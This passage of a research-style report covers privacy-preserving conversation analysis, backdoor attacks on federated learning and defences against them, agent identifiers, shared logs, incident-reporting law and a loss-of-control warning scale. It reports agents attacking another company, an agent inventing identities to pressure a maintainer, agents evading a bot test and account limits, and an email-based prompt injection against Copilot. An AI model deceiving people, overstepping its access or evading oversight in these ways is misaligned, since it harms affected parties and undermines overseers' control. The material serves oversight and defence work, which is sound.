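Even the "high privacy" setting gives a weak guarantee. With a total ε of 5, including one conversation could make a result up to 148 times as likely, compared with 1.1 times when ε is 0.1. The guarantee also covers only one conversation, so a person who has had many gets less protection. These are worst-case limits, and real leakage may be much smaller. In a simple test of whether a detector could tell if a sensitive health conversation was in the data, it scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy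 of Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. Urania's advantage is small, but the much more successful attack on Clio shows that simple tests understate what a determined attacker can extract.

Models judging the descriptions preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but this is the wrong measure for finding faults. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues think that human judges might notice the lost detail more than models do. A fixed list of keywords is also unlikely to contain a word for a fault that nobody has seen before.

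Urania is still useful for describing broad trends. In November 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used it to study what people ask Google's Nano Banana image generator to make. Researchers continue to develop such methods, and *SHIP* (2026) uses Urania as one of its baselines. In all of this work, the operator still holds the original conversations, whereas cryptographic protection of device updates can hide individual contributions even from the operator.

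### Consent and missing customers

People who use a chatbot may not expect anyone to analyse their conversations, even in aggregate. Tamkin and colleagues recognise that some users could find Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. Anthropic has tried to address this by being open, publishing how Clio works, including most of the instructions it gives the models, and consulting civil society organisations. It also points out that its privacy policy permits analysis of aggregated, anonymised data.

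Few users read research papers, but Anthropic also explains Clio on a help page titled *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* The page says that the research version gives employees no access to raw conversations. Its last paragraph adds that results from the safety version can be traced back to individual accounts. Both statements are true, but a user who stopped before the last paragraph would be too reassured.

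Missing data is the more serious problem for detecting misaligned agents. Clio's published results from 2024 left out business customers, and the 2026 trial left out Team, Enterprise and API customers (those who connect their own software to Claude). Anthropic replies that its safety runs cover some API traffic and that its research has since widened. In September 2025, it published its first analysis of a large share of the API traffic it serves directly. The January 2026 edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) again covers business use and reports that people mostly use the API to automate tasks. On Claude.ai, by contrast, just over half of conversations involve a person learning, getting feedback or working through a task with the model. A person following the work can notice a deviation and complain, so outside monitoring would probably help most with the traffic that Clio's early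 studies left out.

Even the safety runs exclude some customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention. These customers could run a similar tool on their own records, but most have far fewer conversations than Anthropic. If a firm with 10,000 conversations used a minimum group size of 50 to protect its staff's privacy, it would miss anything that happened in fewer than 0.5% of them.

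## Federated learning with secure aggregation: checking updates the server cannot see

Anthropic holds the conversations that Clio analyses, but in federated learning the operator never receives the data. For example, a company that wants its phone keyboard to predict the next word could learn a lot from people's text messages, but few people would agree to hand them over. Instead, each phone trains the model on its own messages and sends back only the changes to the model.

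Training happens in rounds. The server sends the current model to a random selection of devices, perhaps 10,000 out of 10 million. Each device trains its copy on local data, then subtracts the original model from the trained one. The difference is the device's update, which has one number for each parameter in the model. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and begins the next round with a new selection of devices.

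A phone's update can still reveal which words its owner typed. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues point out that common language models contain at least one number per word that changes only if the word occurs in the training data. Anyone who sees the update can therefore list the words the owner has recently used.

### Masks that cancel

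Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the protocol that most later systems build on. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One device adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own.

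Suppose the model is a single number, and devices A, B and C have updates of 1, 1 and 10. All arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. A and B agree on the mask 37, A and C on 85, and B and C on 52.

| Device | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +37, +85 | 23 |
| B | 1 | −37, +52 | 16 |
| C | 10 | −85, −52 | 73 |

The three messages add up to 112, or 12 when only the last two digits count. Every mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel out in the sum. The server learns that the average update is 4. But three updates of 4 could have produced the same messages, 23, 16 and 73, with different masks, so the server cannot calculate whether the devices' updates were all 4.

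Phones often lose their connection. If C dropped out after A and B had added the masks they share with it, the sum would be useless. Each device splits the secrets behind its masks into shares and gives one to each of the others, so that if it drops out, enough of the remaining devices can together reconstruct those secrets. But a dishonest server could pretend that C had dropped out, collect the shares and unmask C's message. To prevent this, each device adds a second mask of its own. The other devices will help the server remove either the paired masks or the second mask, but never both for the same device.

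Secure aggregation has a fairly modest communication overhead. With 1,024 devices and about a million numbers per update, each device sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. With 16,384 devices and 17 million numbers, it sends 1.98 times as much. Operators already use secure aggregation at large scale for predictive typing (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, *ACORN*, 2023).

### What a sum can hide

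C's update was ten times as large as each of the others. C may belong to someone with unusual habits, it may be faulty, or an attacker may control it. An operator who saw 1, 1 and 10 would have a reason to investigate, but one who sees only the total, 12, does not.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) studied a word-prediction model with 80,000 participants. An attacker who controlled eight of them could make the model produce a chosen word in chosen sentences half the time, while its accuracy on ordinary text stayed high. Hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs is called a backdoor. Secure aggregation made the attack easier, because the server could not spot the unusual updates or trace them to a device.

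Eight years later, *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (August 2026) describes the same basic weakness, that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and cannot stop a device from submitting a malformed or hostile update.

### Limiting the size of each update

The simplest response is to limit the size of each device's update. Suppose 999 devices each send an update of 1, and a faulty one sends 1,000. The faulty device supplies about half of the sum. With a limit of 2 per update, it supplies about 0.2%.

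A real update is a list of many numbers, so operators need a measure of its overall size. They can cap the largest number in the list, or they can cap the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, which is the list's length as a vector.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested such limits on models that recognise handwritten digits and photographs. Without a limit, a single device could implant a backdoor in one round, but a suitable limit stopped every one-round attack tested.

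If the limit on update size is too tight, learning slows because honest devices have to shrink their updates. Honest updates also get smaller as training goes on, so a limit that works at the start may later be too loose. Lycklama and colleagues therefore set the limit at 1.5 times the median size in each round. To calculate the median, the server has to learn the size of each update, which they consider only a marginal loss of privacy.

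The protection weakens as more devices misbehave. On the digit task, the backdoor almost never worked when the attacker controlled up to 6.6% of the devices in a round, but it worked more than half the time at 26.7%. Few attackers could control a quarter of all phones, but a faulty software release could reach that many in a day. Every affected phone might then push the model in the same wrong direction.

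### Proving that a hidden update obeys the limit

With secure aggregation, the server cannot check directly whether an update is within the limit, and a hostile device will ignore the limit, so each device has to prove that its update complies. The device first sends a commitment, which hides the update but prevents the device from changing it later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it. If the limit were 5, device C could not produce a valid proof for its update of 10. The server would detect the failed check without seeing the update.

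Such proofs can take a lot of time and bandwidth. In RoFL, Lycklama and colleagues' system, proving that each of the 262,000 numbers in an update was within the limit took 154 seconds on a fast machine and 477 seconds on a slow one. The device had to upload 51 MB, 48 times the size of the unprotected update, and the server needed another 19 seconds to check each device's proof.

Random checks cut the device's time from 154 seconds to 9. The server announces which numbers it will check only after the device has committed to its update. If at least 0.5% of the numbers break the limit, about 3,700 random checks miss all of them only once in 100 million attempts. The upload hardly shrinks, because the device still has to commit to every number.

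Checking a random sample of the numbers in an update can miss an attack that changes only a few of them. Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues reject a similar shortcut in another system because one or a few large changes can be enough to corrupt a model. Their own system, ACORN, checks every number and reduces the upload size instead by packing the whole update into a much smaller commitment.

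In RoFL and in ACORN-detect, the basic version of ACORN, the server has to abandon the round when it finds an invalid update, so a single hostile device could keep interrupting training. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) presents a system that removes invalid updates and finishes the round with the rest.

| System | Numbers in the update | Computation per device | Upload per device | If an update is invalid |
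|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, all numbers checked | 262,000 | 154 seconds | 51 MB | Round stops |
| RoFL, random checks | 262,000 | 9 seconds | About 51 MB | Round stops |
| ACORN-detect | 262,000 | 76 seconds | 0.84 MB | Round stops |
| Armadillo | 16,000 | 15 seconds | 0.66 MB | Server removes the update |

The researchers used different computers, so the times are only roughly comparable, but the difference in upload between RoFL and ACORN-detect is far too large for the computers to explain. In full training runs, ACORN-detect added at most 5% to the data that devices sent under plain secure aggregation and multiplied their computation by between 1.8 and 21. The highest figure came from a task with less than a second of training per round, where almost any proof would add a large proportion to the computation.

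A stronger version of ACORN can also remove invalid updates, but it needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages between the server and the devices, while Armadillo needs three. In each exchange, the server has to wait for slow devices. In simulations with 1,000 devices, Armadillo finished in 37 to 55 seconds, while the stronger ACORN needed at least 203 to 341 seconds. Armadillo's devices do more computation, so nearly all of the time saved came from less waiting.

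*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) uses proofs that add only about 160 bytes per device, but the time to generate them rises steeply with model size. The researchers tested their method for choosing which devices take part on a model with only 1,000 parameters.

### Why a small update can still be harmful

A valid proof shows that an update is small, but not that it moves the model in a good direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, and an honest device sends the update (3, 4) while a hostile one sends (4, −3). Both updates have length 5, but they are at right angles. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, a paper from September 2026, has each device prove that its hidden update has a fixed length, which prevents any device from sending a larger update than the others but still lets it choose the direction.

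Small updates can do lasting harm if they concern inputs that honest devices rarely see. Lycklama and colleagues compared ordinary sevens with sevens that have a bar through the middle, as many Europeans write them. An attacker tried to make the model read each kind as a one, using one hostile device in every round, with a limit on the size of updates. For ordinary sevens, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training, because honest devices kept correcting the model. For barred sevens, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds, because few honest devices had any examples that could correct the error.

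A tighter limit would not solve this. Honest phones whose owners have unusual handwriting or vocabulary also send small updates about things that most phones never see, and the model has to learn from those updates to work for these people. The server cannot distinguish a rare fact from a rare falsehood by the size of the update. Adding noise for differential privacy would make rare falsehoods harder to implant, but it would also make the model less accurate.

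The experiment made the attack easier than it would be in practice, because a real server picks devices at random. With 30 devices per round, an attacker would need to control about 3% of all devices to have an average of one in each round. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that slow attacks are unlikely in large deployments, where even 1% would mean hundreds of thousands of phones. This is reasonable for a keyboard with millions of users, but much less reassuring for ten hospitals that train a model together, because each hospital probably takes part in every round.

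### Smaller groups and tests of the finished model

An operator can find a faulty device without proofs by giving up some privacy. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from medical testing, where laboratories pool samples and use the positive pools to work out who is infected. The server divides the devices into overlapping groups and sees the combined model of each group.

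Suppose nine devices form a grid of three rows and three columns, and the server learns the sum for each row and each column. If the device in the centre sends 10 and the others send 1, the middle row and the middle column each add up to 12, while the other rows and columns each add up to 3. The server can then identify the centre device and exclude it. Every device belongs to two groups and sends two masked updates, so the upload roughly doubles.

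The same calculation can also reveal what individuals typed. If only one of the nine owners has typed a particular word, it shows up in one row and one column, so the server can identify that owner. With a single group of nine, the server would learn only that at least one owner had typed the word. As with Clio's minimum group size, larger groups protect people better but hide more faults. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave the choice of group size to the operator.

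Testing the combined model does not reduce privacy, because the server already has the model, and it adds no work for the devices. It works well for detecting faults that damage the model generally, since the operator can see that accuracy has stopped improving. Backdoors are much harder to find this way. *When the Aggregator Cheats*, a study from June 2026, implanted backdoors in language models that answer medical, mental health and legal questions. The hidden behaviour appeared in 70% to 100% of the cases meant to trigger it. In one set of tests on ordinary questions, the altered models scored slightly higher than the unaltered ones on three of the four datasets.

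A tester who does not know the trigger can find it only by chance. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 inputs, finding it with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 random tests, by the rule of three. A failed test also doesn't identify the device responsible. The operator can return to an earlier version of the model, but this discards the training from honest devices since then, and the same device may take part again.

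### Federated training of language models

Federated training of a whole language model would be impractical on most devices, so researchers usually train a small addition to it. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) describes the common method. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, and each device leaves a table *W* unchanged while training two narrow tables, *B* and *A*. The adapted table is *W* + *BA*, where *BA* is the product of the two narrow tables. If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers, while a *B* with 64 columns and an *A* with 64 rows contain only 384,000 between them. In an example from *FedShield-LLM* (2025), this method reduces a device's upload from 1,200 MB to 120 MB.

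The method is hard to combine with secure aggregation, because the average of the products is not the product of the averages. If one device has *B* = *A* = 1 and another has *B* = *A* = 3, the products are 1 and 9, which average 5. Averaging *B* and *A* separately gives 2 for each, so the product is 4. The server can get the exact answer by placing all the devices' tables side by side, but it then needs each device's tables, not just their sum. Devices could instead mask and send the full products, but these again have 9 million numbers. An operator who wants to keep both the masks and the small uploads must accept the less accurate average.

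Even the small tables are large for current proof systems. In *FedAttr* (2026), each of ten participants trained 24.1 million numbers, or 0.75% of a language model with three billion. That is 92 times the size of the largest update in the table of costs. If computation keeps growing in proportion to size, as it did in Bell and colleagues' measurements, an ACORN-detect proof would take about two hours per round on a laptop and six on a phone. The upload would be about 77 MB. RoFL's random checks would need less computation, but its commitments would total 4.7 GB per device.

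Two hours per round might be acceptable for a hospital with its own servers, but is unlikely to be for someone's phone. Ma and colleagues tested Armadillo only on updates of up to about 16,000 numbers, and they exclude language models because they consider federated training of such models generally impractical. Others are working on federated language models nonetheless. *FedGraph* (October 2026), a paper on defending these models against backdoors, still describes the effect of such attacks as underexplored.

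Checks can require less overhead if devices trust something other than a single server. Rathee (2023) presents ELSA, which divides the server's work between two servers run by separate parties. Neither sees an individual update unless they collude. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside non-profit running the second server. Rathee also concedes that no known defence completely stops every attack of this kind.

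All of these proofs protect the server from the devices, so they don't help when the server is the attacker, as in *When the Aggregator Cheats*. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) proposes running the aggregation inside secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor whose work the operator cannot see or alter, and having the devices audit it. In principle, a program running there could inspect every update in full, apply much stricter tests than a size limit, and release only the sum, but the devices' owners would have to trust the chip's maker.

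## Agent identifiers, shared logs and incident reports across organisations

Secure aggregation deliberately hides each device's update from the operator. When agents from different companies interact, each company also sees only part of what happens, though not by design. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. A company may see everything its own agents do and still miss a harmful pattern they are part of, because the pattern arises from how agents from several companies interact.

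One example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A risk assessment found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions there for other agents to follow, including 60 copies of one post by the same actor. A company whose agent obeyed one of these posts might find a single odd action in its logs, such as a vote for an unfamiliar post. It would have little reason to suspect that agents at dozens of other companies had read the same instructions. Only someone with the platform's records, or with logs from many of those companies, could see the pattern.

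The gap is wider for downloaded models, because their developers receive no usage records. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can then run it on their own machines. If GLM-5.2 had misbehaved while Hugging Face was using it to investigate the breach, for example, its developer would have received no record of it. Developers depend on users to report faults in these models, and old copies keep a fault until their owners replace them.

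### Identifiers, monitoring and activity logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, examined three ways to find out where, why and by whom agents are used.

An agent identifier shows others that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. When an agent sends a request to a website, the identifier could be a header, a short line of data sent with the request. The identifier can link to an "agent card", which lists the underlying model, its test results and past incidents, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people responsible for it. If someone reported an agent for a financial scam, a regulator could look up its card and ask the company running the agent to shut it down.

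Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and works best for clear violations, such as an agent exceeding its spending limit. If agents had identifiers, a monitor could also combine records of several agents' behaviour and flag patterns such as pricing agents whose prices move together.

Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Chan and colleagues expect some harm to be delayed or thinly spread. For instance, a hiring agent's bias might become clear only after many companies have used such agents for years. Logs may therefore have to be kept after the agents are no longer in use.

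Different companies would hold these records. The deployer runs the agent for its users and knows what the agent was trying to do. It can see all the agent's inputs and outputs, so it would keep the fullest log. A service provider, such as a bank or a booking site, sees only the requests that reach it, but it is closer to the people the agent affects.

### One harm and three companies

Suppose firm A, a supermarket chain, tells its agent to make sure a lorry is always available. Firm B rents out lorries through C, an online freight exchange that allows free cancellation until the evening before and limits each account to one open booking. The agent opens 30 accounts, books 30 of B's lorries every day, and cancels 29 of them at the last minute. B has by then turned away other customers, so its lorries stand idle, though nobody at A intended this.

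| Company | No identifier or shared log | Identifier only | Identifier and shared log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which runs the agent | A full transcript, but no sign of B's losses | A complaint that reaches the right company | The effect of each booking on B |
| B, which loses business | 29 late cancellations a day, apparently from different customers | One agent, run by A, behind all of them | The order of events, and which bookings to ask A about |
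| C, which runs the exchange | 30 accounts that each obey the limit | One agent evading the limit | Records to settle a dispute between A and B |

A has the best evidence from the start, because its transcript shows the agent opening 30 accounts. But a lorry was always available, so the run counts as a success and nobody has a reason to read the transcript. The identifier links B's complaint to A's agent, which gives A a reason to read the transcript.

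A shared log would let an investigator match the companies' records, provided all three record the same reference number for each booking. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no such log in July and connected their evidence through stolen credentials that both had found.

Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign its own entries, which means attaching a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The log can also be made tamper-evident, commonly by including in each entry a short fingerprint of the previous one. If A later rewrites an old entry, that entry will no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next. A could still sign a false entry, because a signature proves only that A endorsed it.

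Identifiers can also reveal a fault that several firms share. Suppose agents at 20 firms, all built on the same model, develop a milder version of this habit. They make 500 of the 10,000 bookings that C handles each day, and cancel 15% instead of the usual 5%. Each firm makes 25 bookings a day and sees only two or three extra cancellations. C's total rises from 500 to 550, which bad weather could explain. But if every booking carried an identifier that named the model, C could see without reading any transcripts that cancellations by that model's agents had tripled from 25 to 75 a day.

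Agent identifiers work only if the agent sends them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer recognised the attempt and refused. An agent that invents identities is unlikely to disclose that it is an agent, so the deployer would have to attach the identifier in software that the agent cannot change.

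### When no deployer keeps the records

If A runs a downloaded model on its own machines, no outside deployer can add an identifier or keep a log. Chan and colleagues suggest two other kinds of company that could help.

Compute providers rent out the machines that models run on. A customer with thousands of agents uses a lot of computing power, so its provider could notice the demand and ask for proof that the agents carry identifiers. This check would miss a small deployment on an operator's own hardware.

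Service providers could refuse requests from agents that have no identifier. A bank might accept payments only from agents whose deployer it trusts. But an agent can avoid the channel meant for software and use the website as a person would, so the bank would also have to detect disguised agents. Detecting them is already difficult. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried, with another AI model's help, to get past a test meant to keep out bots.

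Chan and colleagues are wary of their own proposals. If agents handle a person's shopping, messages and money, records of the agents' activity would reveal much of that person's life. A few companies provide most rented computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Governments or the companies could abuse the information collected, and a provider with weak security could leak it. Requiring certified agents might also concentrate power. If the most useful services refused uncertified agents, people would have to use a certified company even if it logged far too much or offered nothing in their language.

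The paper therefore suggests starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. It does not call for immediate adoption. Rules could also apply to businesses above a certain size and exempt personal use. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission already does something somewhat similar. It collects identifying information on traders above a set threshold so that it can add up the positions they hold through different brokers. A similar threshold for agents could cover a firm with 10,000 of them and exempt a person with one.

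### What exists in 2026

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to support agent identifiers and to work with developers to understand how agents behave. Two years later, much of the technology exists, but most of the institutions it depends on have yet to be created.

Web Bot Auth is one working method for identifying agents. The agent's operator signs each web request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key the operator has published. This proves that the request came from whoever holds the secret key, but not who they are or whether they are trustworthy.

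Someone has to vouch for an agent's operator. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but that agents still have no widely trusted issuer. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to agents it does not control. This leaves out self-hosted agents, including many that run on downloaded models. Websites had a similar problem with the certificates that secure their connections until the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically. Chan and colleagues proposed a similar service for agents in 2024. Nobody has built one, and Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to do so.

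Withdrawing a misbehaving agent's credential is also hard. The issuer can cancel it but has no reliable way to tell every website without a central service. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works badly for agents that run for months.

An identifier is of little use if anyone can have as many as they like. Security researchers traced Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents each. Someone with 100 agents can have 99 of them recommend the hundredth. The remedy is to tie every identifier to a verified person or company, but that makes surveillance easier, which Chan and colleagues worry about.

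Requiring identifiers and signed logs is simpler on a shared platform than on the open internet. C can make them a condition of using its exchange, just as it sets rules for cancellations. Reid and colleagues warn that even there, agents from different suppliers may use incompatible identity systems.

### Reporting duties in force in December 2026

A company can also learn about another company's incident from a regulator, if the law requires someone to report it. The EU AI Act requires such reports from providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. These providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies, according to the rule as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European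 Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

For the companies that sign it, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies the number of days that "without undue delay" leaves open. The final version, from July 2025, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days from when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. The Commission published a reporting form on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

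California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents" involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It does not cover models that reach the same capability with less computation.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
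|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law. The code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury caused by loss of control or by tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
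| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests; yearly anonymised summary from January 2027 |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Covering internal use is useful because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

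The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. This duty was expected to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's consultation notice *AI Act* (2025). The EU then amended the Act, with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates for the high-risk requirements as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The reporting duty probably has little practical effect until then. The amendments also put the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

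The Hugging Face breach fits these rules poorly. Nobody was killed or injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only SB 53's clause on deception could apply. Under the EU code, a model's attack on another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. But the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Most of the agents ran the unreleased research model, so only the few that ran GPT-5.6 Sol might bring the incident within the EU rules.

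Even a strict five-day deadline would not have brought an earlier warning, because it would have started only when OpenAI recognised its agents' role on 20 July. Most of the delay over the false tip to the Philadelphia police also came before anyone discovered the tip.

Companies that run similar agents may get no warning from confidential incident reports, because the reports go to an authority. California's first yearly summary could describe an incident almost a year after it happened. To give an early warning, the authority would have to send those companies a short description of the fault within days.

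### Whether near misses count

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use the OECD's distinction between an AI incident, which leads to harm, and an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Most near misses are hazards in this sense. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports on near misses as well as accidents.

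The EU's reporting duty covers only incidents that have led to harm. Under the code of practice, a company may have to update its risk assessment for a model after a near miss, so the AI Office may learn of it indirectly. SB 53 goes slightly further by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if no harm follows. The duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May would almost certainly not have qualified. The invented identities in the UK test might not have either, although the UK AI Security Institute described that case as the first clear instance of such deception in a real-world setting without specific prompting.

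An incident-reporting rule that covers only harm loses a lot of information. Suppose the same fault occurs once at each of 20 companies, and each occurrence has a 5% chance of causing reportable harm. The rule would produce one report on average, with a 36% chance of producing none. If it also covered near misses, it would produce 20 reports, enough to show that the companies have a common problem.

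Deciding which deviations need a full report is difficult because almost any of them could plausibly have led to harm. OpenAI's monitor alone may have detected hundreds of thousands of minor deviations in five months, and an authority could not read a full report on each. Companies could instead report minor deviations as monthly counts by type, and write a full report only if luck or a single safeguard had prevented serious harm. The UK case would probably meet that test, because one alert maintainer kept malicious code out of a public project.

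### An early-warning scale

Intelligence agencies have a method for acting on signs that come before harm. They decide in advance which signs would suggest that a threat is growing, and then look for evidence of them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this to AI systems that depart so far from their limits that operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The paper, published in February by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists seven signs:

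- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of people
- deception
- resistance to shutdown or correction
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access to other systems
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

The paper calls these "indicators", and documented cases of them "indications". The number and setting of the indications determine the warning level.

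| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different deployments, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
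| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

Measurable harm first appears at Level 4, so neither law would require anyone to report most events at the lower levels. Level 3 also depends on evidence from different deployments, so a single company cannot establish that a pattern has reached it unless it runs all of those deployments itself. The scale therefore requires organisations to share evidence, which they mostly do not do.

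The levels are also open to interpretation. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's first three break-ins and the UK test at Level 2. Yet it found unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation in the UK case. Under the February table, two such indicators in one system are enough for Level 3, and three in one case are among the signs of Level 4. The scale has no clear rule for choosing a level when a case matches the descriptions of several. The institute also made these ratings before OpenAI's September disclosures, which make it easier to argue that there is a consistent pattern.

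Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that early warning has limits. New abilities may lead to loss of control in ways nobody has listed, and by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale. AI systems can also act faster than people can respond, so a warning may come too late to contain them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

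### What a useful report contains

Knowing that an incident happened is often not enough to find the same fault elsewhere. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information the agent had. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted, and Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think like people.

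In the freight example, training may have rewarded the agent for securing a booking by any means. C's free cancellation let the agent hoard bookings without paying for them, and the agent may have misread "always available" as permission to evade the account limit. Each explanation suggests a different fix. The developer could change the training, C could charge for late cancellations, and A could rewrite its instruction.

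To choose between them, an investigator needs the agent's activity log, documentation of the system and details of its tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every report include the exact version of the model and system, a description of the tools and a redacted log. An authority can use the version number to group incidents that share a cause. Companies would keep the more sensitive material, such as full prompts, reasoning and records of recent changes, and hand it over if an investigator asked.

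Public accounts of AI incidents usually lack the details needed to investigate them. In 2025, researchers showed that a single email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information why the assistant had obeyed the email or whether the fix was adequate. The AI Incident Database has the same limitation. Its entry on the Hugging Face breach draws on 12 news reports and company statements, and the editors had to infer the incident's date from one of them.

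In an August analysis, the Institute for Security and Technology found that the summer's disclosures varied widely in detail, with the UK report the most thorough. The institute also asked what a standard disclosure form should look like. The fields that Ezell and colleagues propose would be a sensible start.

An incident report cannot include logs that a company has already deleted. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's standard policy was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years after it detected a violation of its rules. If a customer's agent deviated and nobody noticed for two months, a log kept for 30 days would be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

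### How much to share

Sharing helps most with faults that are rare at any one company, because each company would otherwise treat its single case as a one-off. Companies could show that the cases are connected by running a pooled test for change, using only the model's name and version, the type of deviation, the date and a count, none of which reveals what a user typed.

Full transcripts explain far more, but sharing them would put trade secrets and users' privacy at risk. B could learn from A's transcripts the highest price A would pay for a lorry. If competitors could read one another's bookings and prices in real time, their agents might also find it easier to keep prices high, as pricing software may have done in Germany, where petrol prices are public. A central store of transcripts would also attract attackers, because transcripts can contain passwords and describe unfixed flaws.

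Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. A transcript of a million tokens takes up about 4.5 MB as plain text, so a company that produced a million of these a day and kept them for 30 days would need about 135 terabytes. At $25 per terabyte per month, this would cost about $3,400 a month, less than the cost of running METR's AI analysts on a dozen transcripts. Reading and redacting the logs would cost far more. Ezell and colleagues also doubt that regulators have enough people with the expertise to investigate.

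Companies also worry about liability. According to act legal, the Commission says that filing its form is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may partly reassure a company's lawyers, but it does not stop a customer from suing.

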